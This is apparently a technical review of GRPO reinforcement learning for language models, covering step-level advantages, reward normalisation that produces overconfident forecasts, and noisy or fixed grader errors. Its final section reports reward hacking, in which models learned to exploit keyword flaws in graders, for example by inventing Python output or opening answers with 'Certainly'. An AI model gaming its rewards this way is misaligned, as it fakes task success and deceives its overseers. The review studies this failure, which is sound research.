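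A small weight helps by giving noisy states less influence than states where the comparison is informative. It does not separate skill from luck within a state, because it shrinks both, so a lost Gamble would still score eleven times as badly as Safe. In the shopping example, AdaStep changed the two scores to +1.07 and +0.35, which are both positive but still unequal.

The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with different methods. GraphGPO is the method that Cheng and colleagues propose.

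| Experiment | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 (GraphGPO) |
| Cheng and colleagues | WebShop | 75.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 (GraphGPO) |
| Wang and colleagues | ALFWorld | 80.5 | 92.7 | 97.7 (AdaStep) |
| Wang and colleagues | WebShop | 66.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 (AdaStep) |

Step-level comparison clearly helped on ALFWorld in both experiments. The ranking of the newer methods is less certain, because GRPO's result on WebShop differs by about 9 points between the two experiments, which is more than the gap between GiGPO and either newer method. The benefit also depends on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Wang and colleagues found that GiGPO and GRPO both reached 71.1% on ALFWorld, while on WebShop GiGPO reached 64.6% and GRPO 38.8%.

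GraphGPO deals with later luck differently. It combines all the attempts into a map of the states they visited and finds the shortest recorded route from each state to the goal. A step scores well if it leads to a state near the goal, even if the attempt later failed. This makes sense in a deterministic environment, because the policy could follow the recorded route again. Cheng and colleagues' proofs, including one that the step scores have lower variance, assume such an environment.

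With random events, the shortest route may have worked only by luck. Suppose a quick checkout page works 10% of the time, while a slower one always works but takes an extra step. If eight attempts use the quick page, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. If one does, the map places the quick page closer to the goal, and so gives the step leading to it a higher score than the step leading to the reliable page. GraphGPO also includes the score of the whole attempt, which has the opposite effect.

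Step-level methods also need enough matching states. AdaStep can estimate a weight only if a state's group includes at least two different actions with at least two returns each. Otherwise it uses a weight of 1, which worked better than the alternatives Wang and colleagues tried but doesn't reduce the noise in those groups. On a live website, a changed price or advertisement could make two visits to the same page look like different states. Cheng and colleagues avoid some of this by using only the deterministic parts of what the agent observes. But ALFWorld and WebShop are self-contained simulations, so results from them are weak evidence about agents whose tools fail or whose web pages change between attempts.

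## What changes when rewards are divided by their spread?

Dividing rewards by their spread often changes only the size of a task's update. But when rewards depend on luck, it can also reverse the update's direction, so that training settles on the worse action.

Standard GRPO gives each attempt in a group the score

scoreᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rewards 10, 10, 0 and 5 have a mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of about 4.15, so their scores are +0.90, +0.90, −1.51 and −0.30. If every reward were 100 times as large, the scores would be practically the same. One step size can therefore suit tasks with very different reward scales. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, add that researchers have repeatedly seen the division stabilise training and make better use of each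 sample, without a clear theory of why.

Within a single task, dividing by the standard deviation is harmless if the group is very large and luck is private. The standard deviation then hardly varies between groups, so the algorithm divides every score by nearly the same number. In the Safe/Gamble game at even odds, that number is 3.5, which reduces the average signals from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.14 and −0.14. The number changes as the policy learns, but it is the same for both actions, so the equilibria don't change.

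The best action also keeps the highest average score if each action's reward is fixed, because a higher reward gives an attempt a higher score whatever the other attempts in the group earn.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Most GRPO training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards, private luck can't reverse the update, whatever the group size. An attempt's average score depends only on whether it was marked right or wrong, so an action's average score increases linearly with its chance of success. Because the scores in a group also add up to zero, an action's average score must be its true advantage times a positive number.

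Bay and Yearick show exactly what the division does to such a group. Suppose k of G attempts are right. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

A right attempt scores (G − k)/(Gσ) and a wrong one −k/(Gσ). Multiplying each score by the gradient of its attempt's log-probability, and averaging over the group, gives

update = [k(G − k) / (G²σ)] × (s₊ − s₋) = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

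Here s₊ is the average gradient of the right attempts and s₋ is the average gradient of the wrong ones. The last step uses k(G − k)/G² = σ². So the σ that GRPO divides by also scales the resulting update.

Bay and Yearick use this identity to relate three methods. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its factor is σ² instead of σ. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO) keeps the division but discards groups in which σ is zero, because all the attempts were right or all were wrong, and samples more prompts to replace them. With eight attempts, the factors are:

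| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under GRPO, the factor for a group with one right answer is 66% of the factor for an evenly split group, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the spread therefore shifts weight towards prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Dr. GRPO's designers called this a difficulty bias and removed the division for that reason.

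In very large groups, GRPO's average update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of success, instead of the gradient of p. Since 2 arcsin √p rises with p, a prompt with its own weights has the same best policy either way. But the slope of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a 50% success rate and 4.6 at 5%. When prompts share weights and improving on one makes another worse, GRPO can lead to a different tradeoff between them.

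Small groups weaken this effect. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer and contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on average, groups of eight give a prompt with this success rate 54% of its large-group update, compared with 93% for a prompt with a 50% success rate. The harder prompt therefore gets only about a third more weight than the easier one, whereas with large groups it would get more than twice as much. To reach 95% of its large-group update, the harder prompt would need groups of 69 attempts, while the easier prompt would need groups of 11.

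Bay and Yearick estimate that dividing rewards by their spread raises the share of weight on very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7% on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

### The case for dividing

Ge and colleagues defend the extra weight as a sensible choice of step size. A large step can overshoot where the slope of the average reward changes quickly as the model's weights move. A standard rule therefore makes steps inversely proportional to this rate of change, called the curvature. For right-or-wrong rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards limits the curvature near the current policy. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore allows larger steps on prompts where they are safer.

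They then compare guarantees on how fast training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. GRPO has the better guarantee if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and updates, is below 0.4, the value for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. The last assumption held only roughly, because the prompts' gradients were nearly independent early in training but became more closely related later. Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that picks prompts in proportion to their standard deviation, and its guarantee holds even if prompts interfere with each other.

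In their experiments, the benefit of dividing by the spread depended on how varied the prompts were. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and compared standard GRPO with a version that only subtracts the mean. By iteration 300, standard GRPO was ahead by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones, although the gap narrowed later. A 7B model showed a similar pattern on harder problems, in a single run. When the 7B model could already solve most of its training problems, dividing by the spread made no clear difference across three runs.

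None of these experiments involved luck, because the checker always gave the same answer the same mark. They are good evidence that dividing by the spread can help on mathematics problems, but they don't show whether it is safe when outcomes are random.

### Private luck in small groups

When groups are small and rewards can take more than two values, private luck can reverse the update, because a lucky or unlucky reward changes the standard deviation as well as the attempt's distance from the mean.

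The effect is clearest in a group of two. If the rewards differ by d, each is d/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also d/2. The scores are therefore +1 and −1, whether the difference is 1 point or 1,000. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the same result as a pairwise preference. The objective then depends on the probability that one response's reward exceeds the other's, regardless of the margin.

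Suppose Gamble now pays 20 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 8, well above Safe's 5. But in a pair with one Gamble and one Safe, Gamble loses 60% of the time, so its average score is

0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

Pairs of the same action don't matter. Two plays of Safe both score zero, and the scores of two Gambles cancel. A mixed pair comes up with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is again the probability of Gamble, and moves θ by half of Gamble's score. The average update is therefore

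2p(1 − p) × ½ × (−0.2) = −0.2 × p(1 − p)

Without the division, Gamble would score 7.5 above the pair's mean when it won and 2.5 below it when it lost. Its average score would be 0.4 × 7.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = +1.5, and the average update would be +1.5 × p(1 − p). The policy would therefore learn to gamble, whereas the division makes it learn always to play Safe and earn 3 fewer points per play on average.

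Dividing by the spread can also make training favour a gamble that averages less than Safe. For example, a gamble that pays 6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise averages only 4.8, but it beats Safe in 80% of mixed pairs. In the original game, Gamble has the higher average and also wins more often than it loses, so with pairs the division doesn't make training favour the option with the lower average.

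Larger groups help, but how much depends on how often the policy already gambles. For the gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.4, the results are:

| Attempts per group | When the average update favours Gamble |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never |
| 4 | If the policy already gambles more than about 97% of the time |
| 8 | If the policy already gambles more than about 28% of the time |

With eight attempts, a policy that starts out gambling half the time will tend to learn to gamble, while one that starts at 10% will tend to give up gambling. This is because a policy that seldom gambles usually produces groups with at most one Gamble. If one attempt gambles and the other seven play Safe, the gamble scores +2.65 when it wins and −2.65 when it loses, whatever the payoffs. A lone gamble's two possible scores are equal and opposite in a group of any size, though they are larger in bigger groups. So for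 any group size, training pushes the policy towards Safe if its probability of gambling is low enough.

### One outcome for the whole group

If a single draw decides whether all the Gambles in a group win or lose, the update can point in the wrong direction even when the group is infinitely large. Each group then has only two reward values, one for Gamble and one for Safe, and dividing by the spread again removes the size of the gap between them. Gamble is above the mean in 40% of groups and below it in 60%, so its average score is negative for every mix of the two actions.

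Forecasting has this structure, because all forecasts of an event are usually scored against the same real outcome. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a large group of forecasts is split evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is again the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

| | Event occurs (70%) | No event (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 |
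| Reward for forecasting 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| Group mean | −0.231 | −1.753 |
| Margin of the 0.9 forecast over the mean | +0.126 | −0.549 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.126 | 0.549 |
| Normalised score of the 0.9 forecast | +1 | −1 |

The true advantage of the 0.9 forecast is its average margin:

0.7 × 0.1257 + 0.3 × (−0.5493) ≈ −0.077

It is negative, as it should be, because 0.7 is the correct forecast. After the division, the average score is

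0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

The overconfident forecast of 0.9 loses more than four times as much when the event doesn't occur as it gains when the event does. But the standard deviation is also larger by the same factor when the event doesn't occur, so dividing by it makes the loss and the gain the same size. The comparison then depends only on how often each forecast scores higher, and the 0.9 forecast scores higher 70% of the time. A forecast of 0.99 would beat 0.7 in the same way.

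If the trainer could score each forecast against a separately drawn outcome, the problem would disappear in large groups. Each group would then contain both outcomes in nearly fixed proportions, so the standard deviation of its rewards would hardly vary. But a real event usually has only one outcome, so all the forecasts in a group must be scored against it.

### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

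Bereket and Leskovec tested whether this happens in training by comparing standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO and PPO, all with the same logarithmic reward.

Their first test used artificial data, so they knew the true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random to 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each question had one answer sampled at that rate. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that set, for each category, the probability of giving each of 99 possible forecasts, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

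Standard GRPO learned to forecast the upper limit, 0.99, for categories with a true rate above 0.5 and the lower limit, 0.01, for those below. The other three methods learned forecasts close to the true rates.

The second test used real CRISPR screens, biology experiments in which researchers reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to forecast the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The model made four attempts at each question during training and was then tested on genes that were not in the training data.

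The table shows three measures for each test. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event occurred, with forecasts grouped into ten ranges. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Test | Method | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
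|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Artificial data | GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Artificial data | RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Artificial data | PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR | GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR | GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CRISPR | RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CRISPR | PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

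The first calibration error is roughly what the extreme forecasts would produce. If categories' true rates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, they average 0.75, which is 0.24 below a forecast of 0.99. Accuracy hardly changes because a forecast of 0.99 is on the same side of 0.5 as the correct forecast of, say, 0.7, so a trainer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. Ranking suffers because GRPO gives the same forecast to events with a 60% chance and a 95% chance.

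In the artificial test, removing the division fixed the problem and nothing else about the method changed, so the test isolates the division well. Bereket and Leskovec also checked clipping, a rule in GRPO and PPO that limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data. They got nearly the same results when they made several updates per batch, even with a very strict limit.

The CRISPR comparison probably overstates the difference a careful trainer would see. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best validation reward, which came late in training. They evaluated GRPO at the same point to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had started falling much earlier. A trainer watching that reward could have stopped sooner.

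### Why overconfidence feeds on itself

Bereket and Leskovec explain the results with an approximate formula. Let q be the event's true probability and r(f, 1) and r(f, 0) the rewards for forecasting f when the event does and doesn't occur. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the policy's average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the average group standard deviations. Leaving out ε, GRPO's average score for the forecast is approximately

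q × [r(f, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − q) × [r(f, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀

Without the two divisions, this would be the true advantage. The approximation assumes a large group, so it is rough for the CRISPR test, which has only four attempts.

They also estimated the average scores directly for an event with a probability of 0.7, using groups of 1,000. When the policy chose evenly among all 99 forecasts, σ₁ and σ₀ were equal and GRPO's scores were close to the true advantages. When the policy concentrated around the correct forecast, GRPO overrated forecasts that were too high, and it overrated them even more when the policy was already very overconfident. As forecasts move above 0.5, σ₀ grows relative to σ₁, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence when it is needed to correct the policy.

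Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend this analysis to events with any number of possible outcomes. They prove that, in the limit of large groups, the division has the same effect on the average update as replacing the true probabilities with different ones. If outcome k has the true probability q(k) and the rewards have standard deviation σₖ when it occurs, the update is the one that would be correct for the "tilted" probabilities

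q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σₖ + ε)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9, dividing 0.7 by 0.1257 gives 5.57, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5493 gives 0.55. The tilted probability is 5.57 / (5.57 + 0.55), or about 0.91. The policy learns as if the event had a 91% chance, and 0.9 is then the better of the two forecasts.

The formula also shows why GRPO went all the way to 0.99 in the artificial test. Suppose the policy's forecasts cluster tightly around x. A small change in the forecast affects the logarithmic reward in proportion to 1/x if the event occurs and 1/(1 − x) if it doesn't, so σ₁ and σ₀ are in the same proportion. Substituting these into the formula and ignoring ε gives

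q̃ / (1 − q̃) = [q / (1 − q)] × [x / (1 − x)]

Each factor is a probability written as odds, so the tilted odds are the true odds times the odds the policy currently forecasts. If the event's probability q is 0.7 and the policy correctly forecasts 0.7, the tilted odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which gives a target probability of about 0.84. Once the policy forecasts 0.84, the target becomes about 0.93. Whenever q is above 0.5, the target is above the current forecast, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest one available.

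Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, gives the same formula for the odds. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in their calculations with the Brier score and suspected that the problem affects all scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

The tilt doesn't necessarily make forecasts more extreme at every step. Ye and colleagues prove that it does if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. With three or more outcomes, it can instead move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviation of rewards is twice as large when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does. The tilted probabilities are about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the second outcome now has the highest probability.

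### A test on real events

Ye and colleagues tested dividing rewards by their spread on a larger model that searches for its own evidence. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, read news articles published up to a given date and forecast the outcomes of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each of two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, they trained the model with and without the division and kept everything else the same.

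They then evaluated each version on 3,188 forecasts of later events. Lower Brier scores and higher logarithmic scores are better:

| Training reward | Division | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Dividing by the spread made both scores worse under both rewards. The Brier-reward runs produced 121 unusable answers with the division and 3 without it, and these accounted for some of the gap because they got the worst possible score. But the gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs. The models trained with the division were more confident and less well calibrated, but their accuracy in naming the most likely outcome was not significantly different.

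The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in Ye and colleagues' main comparison. If the two evaluations are comparable, training with the division made the model's probabilities worse.

This experiment is closer to practical use than the CRISPR test, but it fits the theory less closely. The proof assumes that all attempts in a group have the same evidence, but here each attempt ran its own searches. Training used groups of 16, which is far from the large-group limit. The statistical tests measure how results vary between questions, not between repeated training runs.

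### When the size of a reward carries information

Dividing by the spread can also cause problems across tasks, because it removes the difference between high and low stakes. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Plan-R1*, when they trained a system to plan a car's path. A collision or leaving the road reduced the reward to zero, while comfort, speed and progress affected it much less. After initial training on human driving, nearly 80% of the groups of attempts had no safety violations, so the attempts in them differed mainly in qualities like comfort. GRPO scaled up those small differences until they counted about as much as the difference between a safe path and a crash.

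A simplified example shows how this can reverse an update. Suppose a brisk driving style earns 0.1 more than a cautious one in 80% of scenes and 1 less in the other 20%, where it causes a crash. Suppose also that the policy can't tell the scenes apart, and that each large group is evenly split between the two styles. The brisk style's average scores are

Without the division: 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

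With the division: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6

The policy cannot tell the kinds of scene apart, so the kind of scene is shared luck, and this is the same error as in the forecasting example. A policy that could recognise the dangerous scenes would learn to be cautious in them with or without the division, but the division would still reduce those scenes' weight relative to the others.

Tang and colleagues' solution is to subtract the group mean and then divide by the same constant for every group. The division has the same effect as changing the step size, so a crash keeps its full weight relative to a slightly uncomfortable turn.

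Ge and colleagues tested an intermediate option on mathematics problems. It divides every score in a batch by the batch's standard deviation. Since a batch contains many prompts, one random outcome has much less influence on that standard deviation. With the 7B model on the harder problems, this option did better than subtracting the mean alone but worse than standard GRPO. The methods that best preserve the scale of rewards may therefore learn more slowly on problems where the answer is either right or wrong.

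## Do noisy graders change where training ends, or only how fast?

Random grading mistakes mostly slow training down, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They can also change where training ends if something besides the grade affects the policy, such as a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Mistakes that always favour the same answers can do more damage, because they don't average out as luck does.

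### A grader's mistakes as luck

A grader can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). If these mistakes are random, they are luck. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average. Its luck is +0.2 when the grader accepts it and −0.8 when it is rejected.

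What matters for training is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO. Let w be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. The average reward is

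q = (true-positive rate) × (1 − w) + (false-positive rate) × w

Since each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ, so the average scores are

right answer: (true-positive rate − q) / σ

wrong answer: (false-positive rate − q) / σ

The difference between them is J/σ.

To see what this does to the policy, suppose a single weight z sets the share of wrong answers, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As in the Safe/Gamble game, the gradient factor is 1 − w after a wrong answer and −w after a right one. The average update of z is therefore −η × w(1 − w) × J/σ. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much, which gives

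average change in w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls if J is positive and grows if J is negative. If J is zero, the share stays the same on average, although it can still drift in a single run.

Small groups change the speed of training but not its direction, because the graders' mistakes are private luck and there are only two possible rewards, unlike in the forecasting example.

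Suppose 80% of the policy's answers are wrong and the grader is the one above. Then q is 0.40 and σ is 0.49. Right answers score +0.82 on average and wrong ones −0.20, so the gap is 1.02. The gap would be 2.5 with a perfect grader, so the policy learns about 41% as fast with this one. Single updates can still push the policy the wrong way, because a right answer that the grader rejects scores −0.82 and a wrong answer that it accepts scores +1.22.

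### How much slower?

Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise as a change of speed, so that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. This leaves out σ, which also depends on the grader's mistakes and matters a great deal late in training. If the grader sometimes rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers after t updates is eventually about

w ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt), where σ₀ = √(true-positive rate × false-negative rate)

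If it never rejects right answers, the share is eventually about

w ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

The second falls much faster. When nearly every answer is right and the grader accepts all the right ones, the rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their spread magnifies the few differences that remain. When the grader rejects some right answers, the rewards keep varying however good the policy gets, so dividing by their spread doesn't magnify those differences.

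By these formulas, the grader above needs about four times as many updates as a perfect one to cut wrong answers to 1%, and about forty times as many to reach 0.01%. The noise doesn't change the limit, but no fixed amount of extra training makes up for it at every level of accuracy.

If the trainer adds a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back towards its starting version, a noisy grader changes where training ends. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens the effect of the reward. In the two-answer version of Rad and colleagues' equation, with the reward term weighted ten times as heavily as the penalty, a policy that starts with 80% wrong answers ends with about 13% under a perfect grader and about 30% under the noisy one. The gap would remain however long training continued.

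### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped the results at chosen rates. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, and they repeated each setting five times. Accuracy is the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved at the first attempt:

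| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%. Compared with that, accuracy rose when J was clearly positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative, which is good evidence that the sign of J matters.

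The collapse was larger than the theory would suggest for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues point out that the training software gave zero reward to any response that exceeded the length limit. If the model's responses got longer as it got worse, this would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

The experiments are weaker evidence that noise affects only how fast training goes. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, and 1,410 steps were too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would eventually have ended.

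In the two rows with a J of 0.3, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues treat this as support for their late-time rates, but those rates predict that rejecting right answers slows progress more than accepting wrong ones.

A better explanation is that the model never got near the late stage. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a grader that rejects 70% of right answers accepts very little, so σ is about 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. A grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers has a σ of about 0.44 and a gap of 0.68. In groups of eight the two gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because the stricter grader often rejects the whole group. This calculation treats every problem as equally hard, so it explains the direction of the result better than its size.

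### Why other studies disagree

Several other studies that added errors to language models' rewards seem to contradict each other. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found small losses at moderate noise levels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, concluded that noisy data is destructive to training.

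| Study | Errors | Training | Result compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Random, at rates of 20% and 50% | Arithmetic, two models, 500 steps | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Plesner and colleagues | All marks in a group flipped together, 20% of the time | Python, Qwen3 8B, about 260 steps | Less than 1 point lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | The same, 30% of the time | The same | 2 points lower |
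| Zhu and Kang | Wrong answer key for every question | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three passes through the data | 9 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of examples | Database queries, five models, ten passes | 5.7–12.1% lower |

The main difference is whether the errors are random or fixed. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so if the grader rejected a right answer once, it would usually accept it the next time. Zhu and Kang's answer keys never changed. If the key to a question is wrong, the grader rejects the right answer every time and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key. J is then zero or negative for that question, even if the grader's average J over all questions is high.

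Errors in the answer key aren't luck, because the same answer always gets the same mark. The policy learns the wrong answer to the affected question and may get worse at others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, the drop in benchmark scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The wrong keys were also unusually likely to match the model's answers, because they came from the base model's own mistakes. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which training strengthens errors the model already makes.

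Zhu and Kang also found a flaw in earlier evidence that models can learn from entirely wrong keys. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in that dataset were right, for example because a problem had several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed these keys before training.

Plesner and colleagues' flips were mild for another reason. When every mark in a group flips, every score changes sign. If this happens with probability f, the average score is

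(1 − f) × score + f × (−score) = (1 − 2f) × score

At f = 0.1, learning runs at 80% of its usual speed. A group mean cannot remove this shared luck, because the luck reverses the comparison instead of adding the same amount to every reward.

Grading mistakes made independently on each answer do more harm once a policy is good. Suppose 90% of answers are right and the grader flips each mark with probability 0.1. By the same J/σ formula as before, training then runs at about 62% of its speed with an error-free grader. If all eight answers in a group are right, there is a 57% chance that the grader wrongly rejects at least one, and the scores in that group then depend entirely on luck. Flipping the whole group's marks together would leave all eight equal, so it would have no effect.

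The results are consistent with this. Plesner and colleagues measured a final reward of 0.884 without noise. At a 10% error rate, it was 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.863 with separate flips for each attempt, but they did only two runs with separate flips. Even for whole-group flips at a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the study doesn't establish that this much noise is harmless.

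Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors, including experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly flipping grades lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The fixed length would stop slower runs before they finished learning, and the KL penalty would lower the score at which they settle.

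The model matters too, in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by less than 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed its training.

Even rewards with no information have appeared to help. In another experiment in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, which predicts no improvement on average. The gain largely vanished on a newer benchmark, and other model families improved little or got worse. Clipping may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from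 the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score after noisy training is weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

### Can a trainer correct the marks?

If the error rates are known, a trainer can undo random mistakes on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each mark r with

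(r − false-positive rate) / J

With the grader from the earlier example, an accepted answer gets 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a perfect grader. The correction also moves the marks further apart, which adds variance, especially when J is small.

The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so subtracting the group mean and dividing by the spread would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi note that the method therefore applies the correction after normalisation. In mathematics tests where the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, the corrected runs beat the uncorrected one and performed close to training with clean rewards.

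Zhu and Kang tried a related correction, which uses only the false-negative rate, on their fixed wrong keys. It didn't compensate for the wrong keys, even with the true error rates. An error rate measures how often the keys are wrong but doesn't identify which ones, so the correction treats a question with a wrong key like any other.

### Errors that a behaviour can seek out

Some grading mistakes depend on how an answer is written. If a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can earn the reward by using that word. Exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The behaviour reliably produces the extra reward, so the reward isn't luck. It raises the behaviour's average reward, and training selects for the behaviour as it would for a real improvement.

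J can be close to 1 even when the policy can exploit the grader. Suppose half of a policy's honest attempts are right, and in 2% of its attempts it uses a trick that always gives a wrong answer and always passes. If the grader makes no other mistakes, it accepts only about 4% of wrong answers, so J is 0.96. But the trick always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. The policy will use the trick more and more unless its honest attempts improve first, and the grader's false-positive rate will rise as the trick becomes more common.

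Egashira and colleagues tested this by building flaws into a perfect grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write Python code and invent its output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the grader instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at a lower level than with clean training. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

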